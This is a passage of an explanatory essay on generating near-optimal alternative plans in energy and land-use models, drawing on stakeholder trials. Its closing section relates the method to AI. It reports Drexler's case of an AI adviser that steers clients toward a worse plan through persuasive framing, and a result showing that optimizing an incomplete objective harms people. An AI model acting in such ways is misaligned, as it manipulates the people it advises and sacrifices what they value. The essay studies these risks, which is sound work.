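where each p is one technology's share of the electricity. An even split between two technologies gives 0.5, and a 90–10 split gives 0.18. Plans with a more varied supply had higher impacts, with rank correlations from 0.39 for materials to 0.67 for ecotoxicity. The least varied plans ran mostly on wind, while the most varied used more solar, batteries and imports. This doesn't count against showing people different plans, since a set can include one plan that is nearly all wind and another that is nearly all solar. It is a warning to planners who want a mixed supply because they expect it to be more resilient.

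The exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers found high uncertainty in the life-cycle results, and they assumed that the energy technologies in 2050 would be no more efficient and need no less material than today's. They say they aimed to demonstrate the method, not to calculate absolute impacts.

The American study looked for ways to supply the western states with carbon-free electricity by 2045. Its model divided the region into only six zones, so the researchers used a separate procedure to place each plan's wind and solar farms on the cheapest suitable sites, in squares four kilometers across. They called a site risky if it was far from a large city, had many people nearby, or was on almost untouched or heavily developed land. They based the cutoffs on existing wind and solar farms. By this standard, 53% of the solar sites and 85% of the wind sites that appeared in at least one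 plan were risky.

Plans with more "clean firm" power, such as nuclear, geothermal, and gas with carbon capture, needed less risky land. Patankar and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are only rough proxies for conflict. A farm may face no opposition or plenty of it, whether its site is classed as risky or safe.

### Who gets the wind and solar farms

Regional totals can hide large differences in who bears the burden. For each state, Patankar and colleagues looked for the plan that put the least development on risky sites there. Nearly every state could avoid most or all of this development, but other states then had to take more. In the plan that minimized it in California, Arizona had 5,400 square kilometers of solar on risky sites, compared with about 2,500 in the cheapest plan. Development on risky sites could shift among Arizona, California, Nevada and Utah for solar, and among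 Arizona, Colorado, Oregon and Wyoming for wind.

The model had no objective for fairness between states, yet the plans differed greatly on it. This is some of the best evidence for MGA's premise, because where to build is a decision in the model and also determines who is affected. The researchers also identified the plan that spread developed land most equally per person, using that equality as a stand-in for fairness in jobs, views and other local effects.

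The study leaves local taxes, lease payments and employment to future work, and its results do not show how electricity customers would share a plan's extra cost. Arizona might welcome the solar farms if they brought enough income, which a map of land use does not show.

### How difference can mislead

Some omitted objectives depend on things the model has no variable for. Suppose a village has a wind farm that earns €2 million a year in profit. The villagers keep that money if they own the farm, but not if a distant company does. A model with one variable for the farm's capacity represents both cases as the same plan, so no MGA method can offer a choice between them. De Tomás-Pascual and colleagues describe a strand of Portuguese opinion that favors energy communities and citizen-led investment, but their model's variables cover only what to build and where. An analyst could give citizen-owned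 and company-owned farms separate variables, each with its own costs and limits, but would first have to realize that ownership matters.

A search can also produce plans with trivial differences, though which differences are trivial depends on the objective that the model leaves out. Many of the changes in the Hickory Creek plans only added or removed storm-water detention. These changes would hardly matter to a planner interested in where homes and factories go, but they might matter to people downstream, because detention affects flooding.

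Analysts usually respond by choosing which differences count, either exploring only a few key decisions or giving some variables more weight. Hopkins and colleagues point out that an analyst can also discourage plans that repeat a result, such as the flow in a stream, by penalizing every decision that leads to it. Another option is to use what stakeholders say they value to guide the search, as in the study of the campus in Bochum.

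Searching for maximum difference favors extreme plans, which is a problem when the best plan is a compromise. In the earlier example, a town has three sewage sites, each big enough for all ten units. HSJ's first plan puts everything at A, the second at B, and the third at C. If the nuisance at a site grows with the square of the amount treated there, the nuisance is 10², or 100, in every plan. The three plans use different sites but are identical on the omitted objective. Dividing the sewage equally among the sites would reduce the total nuisance to about 33, at a cost only 2% above the minimum.

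Mixing the known plans solves this problem in a linear model, since the equal division is the average of HSJ's three plans. Once Turan and colleagues have mapped the near-optimal region, they can also draw plans evenly from all of it or pick a set that is as diverse as possible. Drawing evenly gives people compromises as well as extremes, but produces many more plans.

After generating 160 plans, Patankar and colleagues picked those that did best on particular criteria, such as the least storage or the smallest area of risky land, instead of using an existing formula to select the few that differed most from one another. They judged the plans they picked more relevant to decision-makers but did not test this in an experiment. Chang and colleagues had conceded much earlier that plans with a higher measured difference do not necessarily give an analyst more insight.

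Finally, every near-optimal plan may share the same fault. All 160 plans for the American West put at least 14,000 square kilometers of wind and solar on risky land, so someone who objects to any such development will reject them all, however different they are. Patankar and colleagues conclude that no affordable plan can avoid building on risky land, but their method doesn't support so strong a claim. Their lowest figure comes from 160 plans that all put their wind and solar farms on the cheapest sites, and a search that minimized risky land directly might find a lower one.

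They are probably right that some risky development is unavoidable, at least for wind. The sites that appeared in any plan cover about 215,000 square kilometers for wind and 68,000 for solar, together three to four times the area the cheapest plan needs. If that ratio and the shares of risky sites apply to the area of each technology, the cheapest plan needs at least 54,000 square kilometers for wind, but only about 32,000 of the wind area is safe. It needs at most 23,000 for solar, and about 32,000 of the solar area is safe. A plan could avoid more risky sites by building less wind or spending more than 10% extra, but searching for more variety within the same limits won't solve a problem those limits cause.

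### When to optimize the omitted objective directly

Once people can name and measure an omitted objective, optimizing it directly is usually better, as with the homes in the river example. To estimate how much better, suppose an alternative lies in a random direction from the cheapest plan, in a decision space with n dimensions. An omitted objective of the form h·x then typically changes by only 1/√n of what it would change over the same straight-line distance in the best direction. For the sewer model's 56 dimensions, that is about 13%, and half the time the change is for the worse. This is only a rough guide to how inefficient an undirected search can be, because real plans do not lie in random directions.

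Computing time is another reason to minimize the area of risky land directly. Each MGA run for the American West took three to four hours, so all 160 would take 20 to 28 days if run one after another. Minimizing the area directly would take a single run, but the model would have to represent individual sites, which would make it larger and slower. Patankar and colleagues write that the land-use criteria should ideally be constraints in the model.

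Other studies have planned for land protection from the start. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network's *Siting Clean Energy and Minimizing Habitat Loss* finds that stronger environmental protection in the western United States adds 3% to the cost of the energy transition by 2050 if the region electrifies heavily, and 10% in a scenario that relies only on renewables. For the whole country, North American Clean Energy's *Net-Zero by 2050 while Minimizing Land-Use Impacts* reports an added cost of about 6.3%. These figures measure the cost of protection, whereas much of the slack in a plan from an MGA search may have gone to differences unrelated to land.

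Science for Conservation's *Power of Place* found that land protections in California were highly effective at avoiding environmental impacts but could raise costs, mainly by reducing the wind power available. Buying wind and solar power from other states could more than offset the increase, though it would require many more transmission lines. None of these studies is a direct comparison with MGA, because their assumptions and definitions of sensitive land differ.

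Life-cycle impacts are also well suited to direct optimization. In the Portuguese study, each impact grows in proportion to how much the system uses each technology, so an analyst could add it to the linear model as a weighted sum. The solver would then find the lowest possible impact within the slack, which might be well below the lowest among the 260 plans.

MGA has the advantage when people can recognize a problem but can't specify it beforehand. Lombardi and colleagues give social viability as an example. Chang and colleagues say MGA is not meant for problems that a model can define clearly. If looking at alternatives reveals a measurable objective, they advise adding it to the model and generating alternatives again.

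Generating alternatives again is worthwhile because a plan that does best on cost and one newly added objective can still do badly on the other objectives. Among the plans for the American West, the one that did most to avoid long-distance transmission lines used 42% more forest than the cheapest plan.

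## How people choose among the alternatives

Near-optimal plans can differ widely on land use and pollution, but someone has to notice the differences and pick a better plan. MGA's remaining premises are that people recognize a better plan when they see it and that a few plans are enough. Energy modelers often generate hundreds or thousands of plans, so people need help to find the good ones. Whoever provides that help can influence which plan they choose.

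### The 1990 experiments

Brill and colleagues ran experiments that compared giving people a few different alternatives with giving them a set of similar ones, such as sensitivity analysis might produce. According to their abstract, the results support the assumption that a person and a computer together make better decisions with the different alternatives. The abstract doesn't give the size of the effect. Lombardi and colleagues write that the earliest MGA experiments dealt with simple problems, and that recent trials confirm and extend the early findings about how people like to explore alternatives.

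The 1990 comparison suggests that different plans are better than similar ones. It does not show whether four plans are better than 40, or whether plans designed to differ are better than plans drawn at random from the near-optimal region.

An objective omitted from the model is easier to test if participants know it before they see any plans. An experimenter can tell them the objective, then score their chosen plans against it. But success in such a test is weak evidence that people will discover an objective they didn't already know.

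### Ways of presenting hundreds of plans

Rosenberg (2012) argued that environmental managers need decision aids that show multiple promising near-optimal alternatives. Modelers can now supply plenty of alternatives, but Lau and colleagues call the best way to present them an open question. One option is to report only what the plans have in common, such as their must-haves, but this discards a lot of information. Another is to show a small sample. Berntsen and Trutnevyte (2017) chose the plans that differed most from one another, while other researchers pick those with the highest or lowest values of some result.

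Clustering sorts similar plans into groups, so an analyst can show one typical plan from each. Kchaou and colleagues used it to reduce about a million hydrogen plans to a limited number of design types. But a typical plan can hide an unusual one. If 99 plans in a group put a substation beside a village and one does not, the villagers will want to see the exception.

A decision tree, like the one for those hydrogen plans, narrows the choice through a series of questions. But the algorithm that builds the tree normally picks the questions that best separate the plans in its data, which may not be the questions people care about.

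Pickering and colleagues put their 441 designs for Europe's energy system in an online dashboard. Users can start with their own concerns, using sliders to filter the designs by nine criteria, and see maps of features such as wind, solar and new power lines in each country.

The town with three sewage sites shows how filtering works. If residents near A accept at most two of the ten units, 30 of the 66 plans that divide the sewage into whole units are left. If residents near B accept at most five, 18 are left, and if residents near C accept at most four, only three are left. If residents near C lower their limit to two, no plan is left, because the three limits add up to only nine units.

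People can filter the existing set of plans, or use interpolation to mix those plans into new ones in real time. But if a user specifies only a goal, such as using as little farmland as possible, the solver returns one of the original plans, usually an extreme one. To see a compromise, the user has to add a limit or set the shares of the mix by hand. Lau and colleagues want more research on making interactive displays effective for communication, decisions and education.

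### Human-in-the-loop MGA

All these tools help people look through a set of plans after the search. Lombardi and Pfenninger (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, use people's choices to guide a second search. They point out that modelers otherwise have to decide which differences to explore without knowing which ones matter to people. Their method has five steps:

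1. The analyst generates a first set of near-optimal plans.
2. Stakeholders explore the plans, for instance on a website, and pick their favorites.
3. The analyst takes the five most popular plans and compares each with the average of the whole set. If a favorite has at least 15% more of something than average, such as battery capacity, the method treats it as wanted. If it has at least 15% less, the method treats it as unwanted.
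4. A new search looks for plans with more of what each favorite suggests people want and less of what it suggests they don't. Another search combines the features of all five favorites, except those that conflict.
5. The stakeholders discuss the new set.

The new searches use an extended version of the SPORES objective:

minimize a × (weighted sum over all locations) + b × (unwanted capacity) − c × (wanted capacity)

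The first part keeps the plans different from one another, and the other two move them toward people's choices. Stakeholders don't have to explain their choices, so the method can work even when they want to keep their reasons private.

No real stakeholders took part in the test. Lombardi and Pfenninger started with 260 plans for a carbon-neutral Portuguese energy system, all within 10% of the lowest cost. Drawing on interviews in Portugal, they assumed five preferences:

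- low energy imports
- onshore wind farms spread across regions
- little new infrastructure overall
- little large infrastructure that needs central planning
- low reliance on hydrogen

For each preference, they picked a favorite at random from the 10% of plans that satisfied it best. The guided search then produced 270 new plans.

They scored each plan by adding up its performance on the five preferences, weighted equally, and counted the plans that scored within 25% of the best. About 18% of the guided plans (roughly 49) met this threshold, compared with about 1% of the original plans (roughly three). The guided method takes about twice as much computing because it needs both searches, but running the original search for another 270 plans would probably have added only about three more good compromises.

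The guided plans did better than the original ones on four of the five preferences, especially low reliance on hydrogen and little central planning. Plans with little new infrastructure became rarer, because pushing some technologies to their limits tends to increase total capacity. Among the good compromises, the original plan with the least concentrated wind still put most of its onshore wind in two regions, while its guided counterpart spread nearly the same total, about 20 GW, much more evenly.

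The third step is the weak point, because a single favorite plan does not show which of its features people like. The plan that represented spread-out wind farms happened to have little onshore wind and a lot of offshore wind. The method therefore treated onshore wind as unwanted, although the assumed preference was only about where to build it. Asking people why they chose a plan would help avoid this mistake, if they are willing to answer.

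The 18% shows that the search can follow preferences it has been given, but not that real people would pick plans that reflect their preferences or agree on one of the compromises. Lombardi and Pfenninger acknowledge that the guided plans seem less diverse overall. A narrower set is less likely to reveal an objective that nobody has thought of, so planners have a reason to keep the original plans too.

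### Trials with real stakeholders

Bergup and colleagues describe two earlier trials with real people, both published in 2025. Esser and others involved stakeholders in modeling the energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum, mainly to make sure that the model represented the campus and the decision properly. The stakeholders did not influence how the search varied the plans, and they found the large set of plans hard to interpret. Vågerö and others gave stakeholders an interactive tool to explore a large set of plans. The researchers inferred the stakeholders' preferences mostly from the technologies they selected, but also asked them to prioritize performance measures chosen in advance by the researchers. The participants appeared willing to pay more for improvements on other objectives.

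Bergup and colleagues wanted to ensure that the plans reflected stakeholders' interests, which ordinary MGA does not guarantee. In their value-focused MGA, people state their objectives before the search and their preferences afterwards. The Bochum trial used the model that Esser and others built.

In the first phase, they interviewed 16 people, including university managers, energy staff, student and employee representatives, utility companies, the state agency that owns the buildings, and a climate group. The interviews produced 11 objectives. Some were the usual ones, such as investment and running costs, but a modeler could easily miss others, such as the number of employees needed to run the equipment and the number of truck deliveries to campus.

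In the second phase, the MGA search, the researchers identified two groups of technologies for most objectives: "drivers", which contribute a lot to the objective, and "avoiders", which contribute little. Pellet boilers and a biowaste plant, for example, are drivers of truck deliveries. The search maximized and minimized each group, and pushed the drivers and avoiders of the same objective in opposite directions. With five slack levels from 1% to 30%, this gave 560 plans. A conventional search that varied one technology at a time gave another 130, and the cheapest plan brought the total to 691, including some duplicates.

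The value-focused plans covered a clearly wider range than the conventional ones on four objectives, including investment cost and the space needed on campus. The comparison is not entirely fair, because there were more than four times as many value-focused plans. For all four objectives, the value-focused search also varied equipment capacity, while the conventional search varied only how much energy each technology produced. Some of the extra range may therefore have come from varying capacity, which an analyst could do without interviews.

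In the third phase, 12 of the original participants gave their preferences, with two answering jointly. They weighted the objectives and considered whether a good result on one could make up for a bad result on another. They largely rejected the idea of simply adding up weighted scores, so the researchers ranked the plans with

V = (w₁v₁^γ + w₂v₂^γ + ...)^(1/γ)

where each v is a plan's score on one objective, from 0 to 1, and each w is that objective's weight. If γ is 1, this is simple addition. A lower γ gives more influence to bad scores, and the researchers used 0.2. Suppose there are two equally important objectives. One plan scores 0.5 on both, and another scores 1 and 0.1. Addition favors the uneven plan, by 0.55 to 0.5, but with γ at 0.2 it gets only 0.36 and the balanced plan wins. This raises a doubt about the Portuguese test, which used simple addition to identify compromises.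 A plan can pass that test while doing very badly on something one group cares about.

Every stakeholder's stated preferences favored dozens of plans over the cheapest one, which ranked between about 50th and 200th out of 691. No plan was in the top 10% for all 11 stakeholders, but their top plans all used a deep geothermal plant and waste heat from the university's data center at full capacity. They disagreed most about how to supply the rest of the heat. Some stakeholders' preferences favored electric heat pumps, and others favored biomass boilers. These differences did not follow institutional lines, so a representative from each department might not have covered them.

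This is good evidence that near-optimal plans can suit people better than the cheapest one, but weaker evidence that people recognize such plans, because a formula ranked the plans. Bergup and colleagues suggest a workshop where the stakeholders discuss their differences, which would also show whether they agreed with the rankings.

The model and the ranking still left out some of what stakeholders raised in the interviews. Several stakeholders considered the system's technical reliability important, but neither the model nor the ranking included it. Others suggested adding a heat store or using waste heat from a nearby wastewater plant, but the researchers lacked the data to include either. The top-ranked plans could therefore still be wrong for the campus.

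### How many plans are enough

In an experiment described in *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024), participants were more likely to feel overwhelmed and confused as the number of options grew. But they were more satisfied choosing from 12 options than from four or 24. With only a few options, they had less chance of finding one they really liked.

This experiment did not test energy plans, which can differ in hundreds of ways, so the best number for planners may well not be 12. Satisfaction also doesn't show that a decision was good, since someone can be happy with a choice among four poor plans or regret a good choice because making it was tiring.

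The Bochum rankings allow a rough estimate of how many plans a person needs to see. If the cheapest plan ranks 50th out of 691 under a stakeholder's preferences, 49 of the other 690 plans, or about 7%, are better. If it ranks 200th, about 29% are better. The table shows the chance that a random selection includes at least one better plan.

| Alternatives shown | If the cheapest plan ranks 50th | If it ranks 200th |
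|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 26% | 74% |
| 12 | 59% | 98% |
| 24 | 83% | Over 99% |

By this estimate, 12 random plans would give every stakeholder a better-than-even chance, but four would be too few for some. The table doesn't measure how much better the plan would be. An analyst who chooses plans deliberately could do better or worse than these odds. A group needs more plans than one person does because its members have to find one they can all accept.

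Ranking or filtering the plans first can reduce the overload. An analyst can generate hundreds of plans, use people's stated preferences to select a dozen, and let people ask for more like the ones they prefer. But filtering by early preferences may remove a plan that would have changed someone's mind. Lau and colleagues note that people's stated preferences can differ from their choices and can change with new information. Including a few lower-ranked plans would give people a chance to discover that they want something other than what they first said.

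### Extreme plans and the power to select

Many MGA methods deliberately search for extreme plans, which people can mistake for recommendations. A plan without onshore wind may only show that Europe could manage without it, but a reader may think the analyst is proposing that plan. Some extreme plans are also wasteful. At Bochum, maximizing certain groups with more than 5% slack produced plans with equipment that the campus would never use, which made investment costs and staffing needs look very high. Bergup and colleagues left these plans out when they compared ranges for those two objectives.

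Analysts can prevent some of this confusion by labeling each plan with what it represents, such as "the least onshore wind possible for 10% more". They can also show compromise plans alongside the extreme ones.

The influence of the person who selects the plans is harder to deal with. Suppose an official in the town with three sewage sites wants to keep site B closed. The official could show the council only two plans, one treating everything at A and the other treating everything at C. Both are near-optimal, and no two plans could be further apart by the metropolitan measure, so the selection looks fair. But the council would never learn that treating everything at B costs less than treating everything at C.

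Modelers choose which variables to explore, how much slack to allow and which results to display. Any of these choices can hide the plan someone would have wanted, even if the modelers are honest. Lombardi and Pfenninger argue that modelers should not decide alone which options deserve attention.

The main reply is that an analyst who presents only the cheapest plan has more influence, since people then see no alternatives. Publishing the whole set and the rule for choosing the sample would also let others check what the analyst left out. In the sewage example, the council could ask for the full list and find the plans that use B, but not a plan that the model never allowed, such as one with a fourth site.

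### The five-level ladder

Lombardi and colleagues respond to the cost and complexity of MGA with a ladder of five levels, so that analysts can use as much of it as they can afford:

1. Acknowledge that near-optimal plans exist and that the study may have overlooked them.
2. Check important claims. If the cheapest plan suggests that a technology is indispensable, minimize that technology within a set budget and see whether it remains.
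3. Show how much choice there is, for instance in the technologies and their locations, and test how the results change with the slack.
4. Map the near-optimal region for the most important variables.
5. Design plans together with policymakers, companies, civil society groups and other stakeholders.

Most studies could easily adopt the first two levels. The second needs only one or two extra runs per claim, and its result is simple to explain. It also avoids overloading people by giving them a direct answer instead of hundreds of plans.

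The ladder was partly inspired by Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation, which ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens have. On the MGA ladder, only the fifth and highest level involves anyone besides the modelers. A study could reach the fourth level by mapping the region completely, without asking anyone which variables to map. Even at the fifth level, stakeholders may help design plans without any say in the final decision. Lombardi and colleagues advise modelers who use MGA interactively to work with experts in participatory research.

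They also call for more field trials in more varied settings. A useful trial could give some groups plans designed to differ and others the same number of near-optimal plans drawn at random. Each group would choose a plan, and the researchers would then show everyone the full set and ask whether they still preferred their choice. This would test whether people can recognize a better plan, and whether the plans they first saw were enough to find one.

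## Presenting AI outputs as options

Many AI systems pursue a stated objective that leaves out some of what people care about. A company might design a video service to maximize viewing time, which is easy to measure, even though it also wants viewers to benefit from watching. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that under certain conditions, optimizing an incomplete objective for long enough leaves people worse off than when they started. If an AI system offered several near-optimal options instead, people might be able to reject the harmful ones. None of the AI research discussed here applies MGA itself to AI outputs, so the evidence comes from related methods and experiments.

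### When an incomplete objective does harm

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the world has attributes that people value, and more of any attribute is always better. The attributes compete for limited resources, so at some point raising one means lowering another. People give a robot (which can stand for any AI system) an objective that contains only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step until its score is as high as resources allow.

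Under the first theorem, if the robot's changes eventually settle into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and get a better score.

The lowest possible value of an omitted attribute may still be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions for real harm. Changing the world far enough in any direction must be impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimization eventually takes people below any given level of utility, however bad, if the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. This holds whichever attributes the objective includes and whatever method the robot uses. The conditions are plausible when each further gain in an attribute matters less to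 people or uses up more resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. People value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system's objective includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. The table adds a starting point and a lower limit of zero for each attribute.

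| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best for the objective | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Option A, 10% slack | 6.4 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 12.7 | 18.9 |
| Option B, 10% slack | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 12.7 | 12.7 |

Optimization can raise total utility from 16 to 20 at first, but total utility then falls to 14.1. Allowing 10% slack makes option A available, which recovers most of the loss. Even 1% slack allows a total of 16. Near the optimum, the last small gains in the objective greatly reduce diversity and well-being, so giving up those gains helps a great deal.

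But option B is also within the slack, and it is worse for people than the optimum. Both options are the same straight-line distance from the optimum, so a search for difference would not favor A. Someone has to compare them on diversity and well-being to see which is better.

Slack helps much less if the trade-off is constant. Suppose each unit of revenue lowers well-being by one unit, well-being can fall from 0 to −1,000, and people care twice as much about well-being as about revenue. Maximizing revenue gives a total utility of −1,000. With 5% slack, revenue must still be at least 950, so the best possible total is −950, and every option harms well-being nearly as much as the optimum does. If the objective can grow without limit, a percentage slack has no meaning, because there is no optimum to measure it from.

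Near-optimal options can therefore protect people from an incomplete objective only when the last gains on that objective cause large losses in what it leaves out. Planning problems are often milder than the theorem's worst case because those losses are limited. For example, a sewer plan can't demolish more homes than a town has.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest that the robot could leave every omitted attribute unchanged, but they admit that this is difficult when there are many and some are unknown. Alternatively, people could keep revising the objective to contain whatever they currently care about most. If the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between revisions, each step makes people better off. If it might waste resources, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Revising the objective resembles changing a planning model after people complain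 about its optimum, except that the robot has already changed the world by the time people respond, whereas people who see a set of plans can reject one before anyone carries it out.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

Machine learning has a close counterpart to the near-optimal region. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models can often predict the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a murder. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose error exceeds the lowest achievable by no more than a small tolerance, which works like slack.

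*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from lending. The researchers trained several kinds of model on data from the credit-scoring company FICO to predict whether people would default on a loan. They measured how much a model relied on a piece of information by scrambling that information and checking how much the model's error increased.

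| Model | Accuracy | Increase from scrambling an outside risk estimate | From scrambling recent credit inquiries | From scrambling revolving debt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The accuracies differ by less than their margins of error, but the models rely on very different information. A bank that distrusts the outside risk estimate could choose logistic regression over boosted trees and lose no accuracy. The training objective did not account for which information the bank trusts.

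For some simple models, computers can now list the whole set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and Chen, 2022) was the first paper to do this for small decision trees, which make predictions through a short series of questions. An interactive tool called TimberTrek displays the 1,365 best trees for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Rudin and colleagues make essentially the argument for MGA when they write that users can find a model that fits their knowledge of the subject "even when that knowledge was not specified in advance". They say that, in their experience, users rarely accept the first model they see, because they notice flaws in it, but they don't report a controlled test of whether users choose better from the full set.

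With a complete list, a computer can also check every model against a criterion that someone adds later, such as fairness between groups, and find the best one. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) gives interpretability and robustness as other criteria for choosing.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that computing a neural network's exact Rashomon set is generally intractable, so researchers use the good models that their training runs happen to produce. The paper also distinguishes the number of good models from how much their predictions differ and whether they rely on different information. Two networks can have different weights and still make the same predictions, just as two sewer plans can differ in ways that don't matter.

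Newer methods avoid enumerating the full Rashomon set. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes one, PRAXIS, which finds more of the set than earlier approximations and runs far faster than full enumeration. Other methods find only the extremes of the set, much as energy modelers do when they look for must-haves.

### AI advisers that offer plans

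In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that even very capable AI systems could offer sets of plans and let people choose. Drexler wrote, "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options." The options would have "potentially incommensurate combinations of costs, benefits, and risks", because human preferences may not fit any known formula.

This is closer to a multiobjective method than to MGA, because Drexler would judge the options by Pareto criteria. An adviser that considered only cost and pollution would therefore drop plan Q from the earlier river example, even though it spared 55 homes. Drexler partly addresses this problem by suggesting that AI systems use models of human concerns to avoid overlooking important considerations. Such a model would probably include homes, but it might miss something that matters only in one town.

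Drexler also considered whether an adviser would manipulate its clients. Suppose plan X is worth 10 to a client, who has a 50% chance of accepting it. Plan Y is worth 8, but the adviser can describe it persuasively enough to raise the chance to 90%. If developers optimize the adviser for results, it will recommend Y, because 0.9 × 8 is 7.2 and 0.5 × 10 is 5. If they instead optimize it for the value of a plan assuming the client accepts, it will recommend X and gain nothing from persuasion. Drexler warned that competition could still favor manipulative systems if developers measure success by how popular the advice is.

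Drexler thought people would usually have time to consider strategic plans, but that a decision maker in a hurry could make "a quick, gut choice" from the menu. A quick choice depends heavily on the options being good, because a hurried person is less likely to notice what they all leave out.

### A range of reasonable answers

People often ask language models questions that have several defensible answers. Researchers in pluralistic alignment study how AI systems can reflect different values and opinions. In one approach, called Overton pluralism, a model presents the full range of reasonable answers instead of picking one.

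*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests judging such a set by its coverage and validity. Coverage is the share of the views people support that the set includes. Validity is the share of the set that matches a view people support. If people support five views, and a model gives four answers, three of which each match a different one of those views and one of which matches none, coverage is 60% and validity is 75%. A model could get perfect coverage by listing every conceivable opinion, but its validity would be poor.

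Validity, like slack, keeps bad options out. But both measures need a list of supported views, so they can't reward a model for raising a good option that nobody has thought of. Finding such options is one of the main reasons to use MGA.

A balanced tone doesn't guarantee that an answer covers a wide range of views. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a study by Poole-Dayan and others in which models that covered more views tended to score lower on political neutrality. *POW* (2025) found that most of the models it tested would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that were both economically right-wing and liberal. Someone reading their answers might not know that these positions were missing.

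### Experiments with several AI answers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested whether people make better decisions with advice from several AI models. The advice came from decision trees in a Rashomon set, each exactly 70% accurate on the test cases. In the main experiment, 260 participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the other person again. Each participant made 50 predictions and could change each one after seeing advice from one, three or five trees.

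In the income task, average accuracy was 70.6% with one tree and 73.7% with three. In the dating task, median accuracy rose from about 64% to 68%. Accuracy in the reoffending task did not differ significantly between one tree and three, and five trees were not significantly better than one in any task. When five trees split three to two, seeing their advice did not significantly improve people's answers.

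Disagreement among the trees did help participants keep correct answers, though. When participants predicting incomes were right at first, they kept their answer only 21% of the time if all three trees were wrong, but 60% of the time if one tree agreed with them. People may therefore trust a menu too much if its options are all alike.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about options. Each question had two possible answers, so adding trees gave people more opinions about those answers rather than more options to choose from. Each question also had a correct answer, and Tsuchiya and Baba note that in such cases, averaging advice or taking a majority vote usually works better than letting people select from it. A town choosing where to put a sewage plant can't determine what residents value by averaging advice.

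*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) comes closer, because its participants could choose new options. The study added compromises and reframed alternatives to moral dilemmas that originally had two choices. People picked one of the additions 60% of the time when humans had written them and 62% when the language model GPT-5 had. People clearly wanted more than the original two choices, but the study does not show that their decisions improved.

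*More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* reports a randomized trial in which help from a language model increased the number of alternatives that 305 business students generated. More alternatives are useful only if some are both good and different. In 1990, Brill and colleagues compared deliberately different planning options with an equal number of ordinary ones, but the trial did not include such a comparison.

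### How alike a language model's answers are

Asking a language model the same question repeatedly may not produce several options. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians and 12 language models 50 medical dilemmas, each with two reasonable recommendations. The physicians typically split about 18 to 7. The researchers asked each model about each case ten times, and 11 of the 12 models gave the same recommendation every time in at least half the cases.

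The models' answers often mentioned values on both sides, so a patient could read a balanced discussion and still get the same recommendation every time. Different models had different priorities, which suggests that asking several models may offer more choice than asking one model several times. But the experiment required a single recommendation, so it doesn't show what the models would have offered if asked for alternatives.

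For creative and other open-ended questions, even different models can give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 questions. They scored similarity on a scale where identical texts get 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a question was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

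Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the problem. Answers to the same question share a topic and style, so even pairs with different ideas typically score about 0.7, and 20–32% of them score above 0.8. Pairs in the earlier study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after allowing for topic and style. Neither study measured how varied human answers would be.

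Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for a metaphor about time and received 750 answers. About 80% compared time to a river. If someone drew four of these answers at random, the chance that all four mentioned a river would be about 42%.

Rewording the request made the answers look more varied by the text measures and made the most common idea less dominant. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to about 4, a change that could be due to chance. Most of the unusual metaphors came from 132 answers that offered several metaphors at once, and 26 of the 37 comparisons in the collection appeared only in those answers. This suggests asking for a list instead of asking again, because a model writing a list can avoid what it has already written, much as HSJ avoids what earlier plans used. But five of the 15 models produced most of these lists,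 so the difference may partly reflect the models.

Using more models may not add many new answers either. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared one-word answers from 105 models, and every answer from 27 of them was also given by at least one other model. Plans for a town may vary more than metaphors or single words, but these studies did not test that.

### Where the comparison with MGA breaks down

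An MGA plan has a calculated cost and satisfies every constraint in the model, but a language model's suggestion usually comes with neither assurance, so it may be too expensive or impossible. Without a way to score the suggestion, nobody can tell whether it is within 10% of the best answer.

If an analyst uses another AI model to score the suggestions and keeps only those close to the top score, the cutoff could remove options that some people would choose. Jiang and colleagues found that AI judges matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about which of several good answers they preferred.

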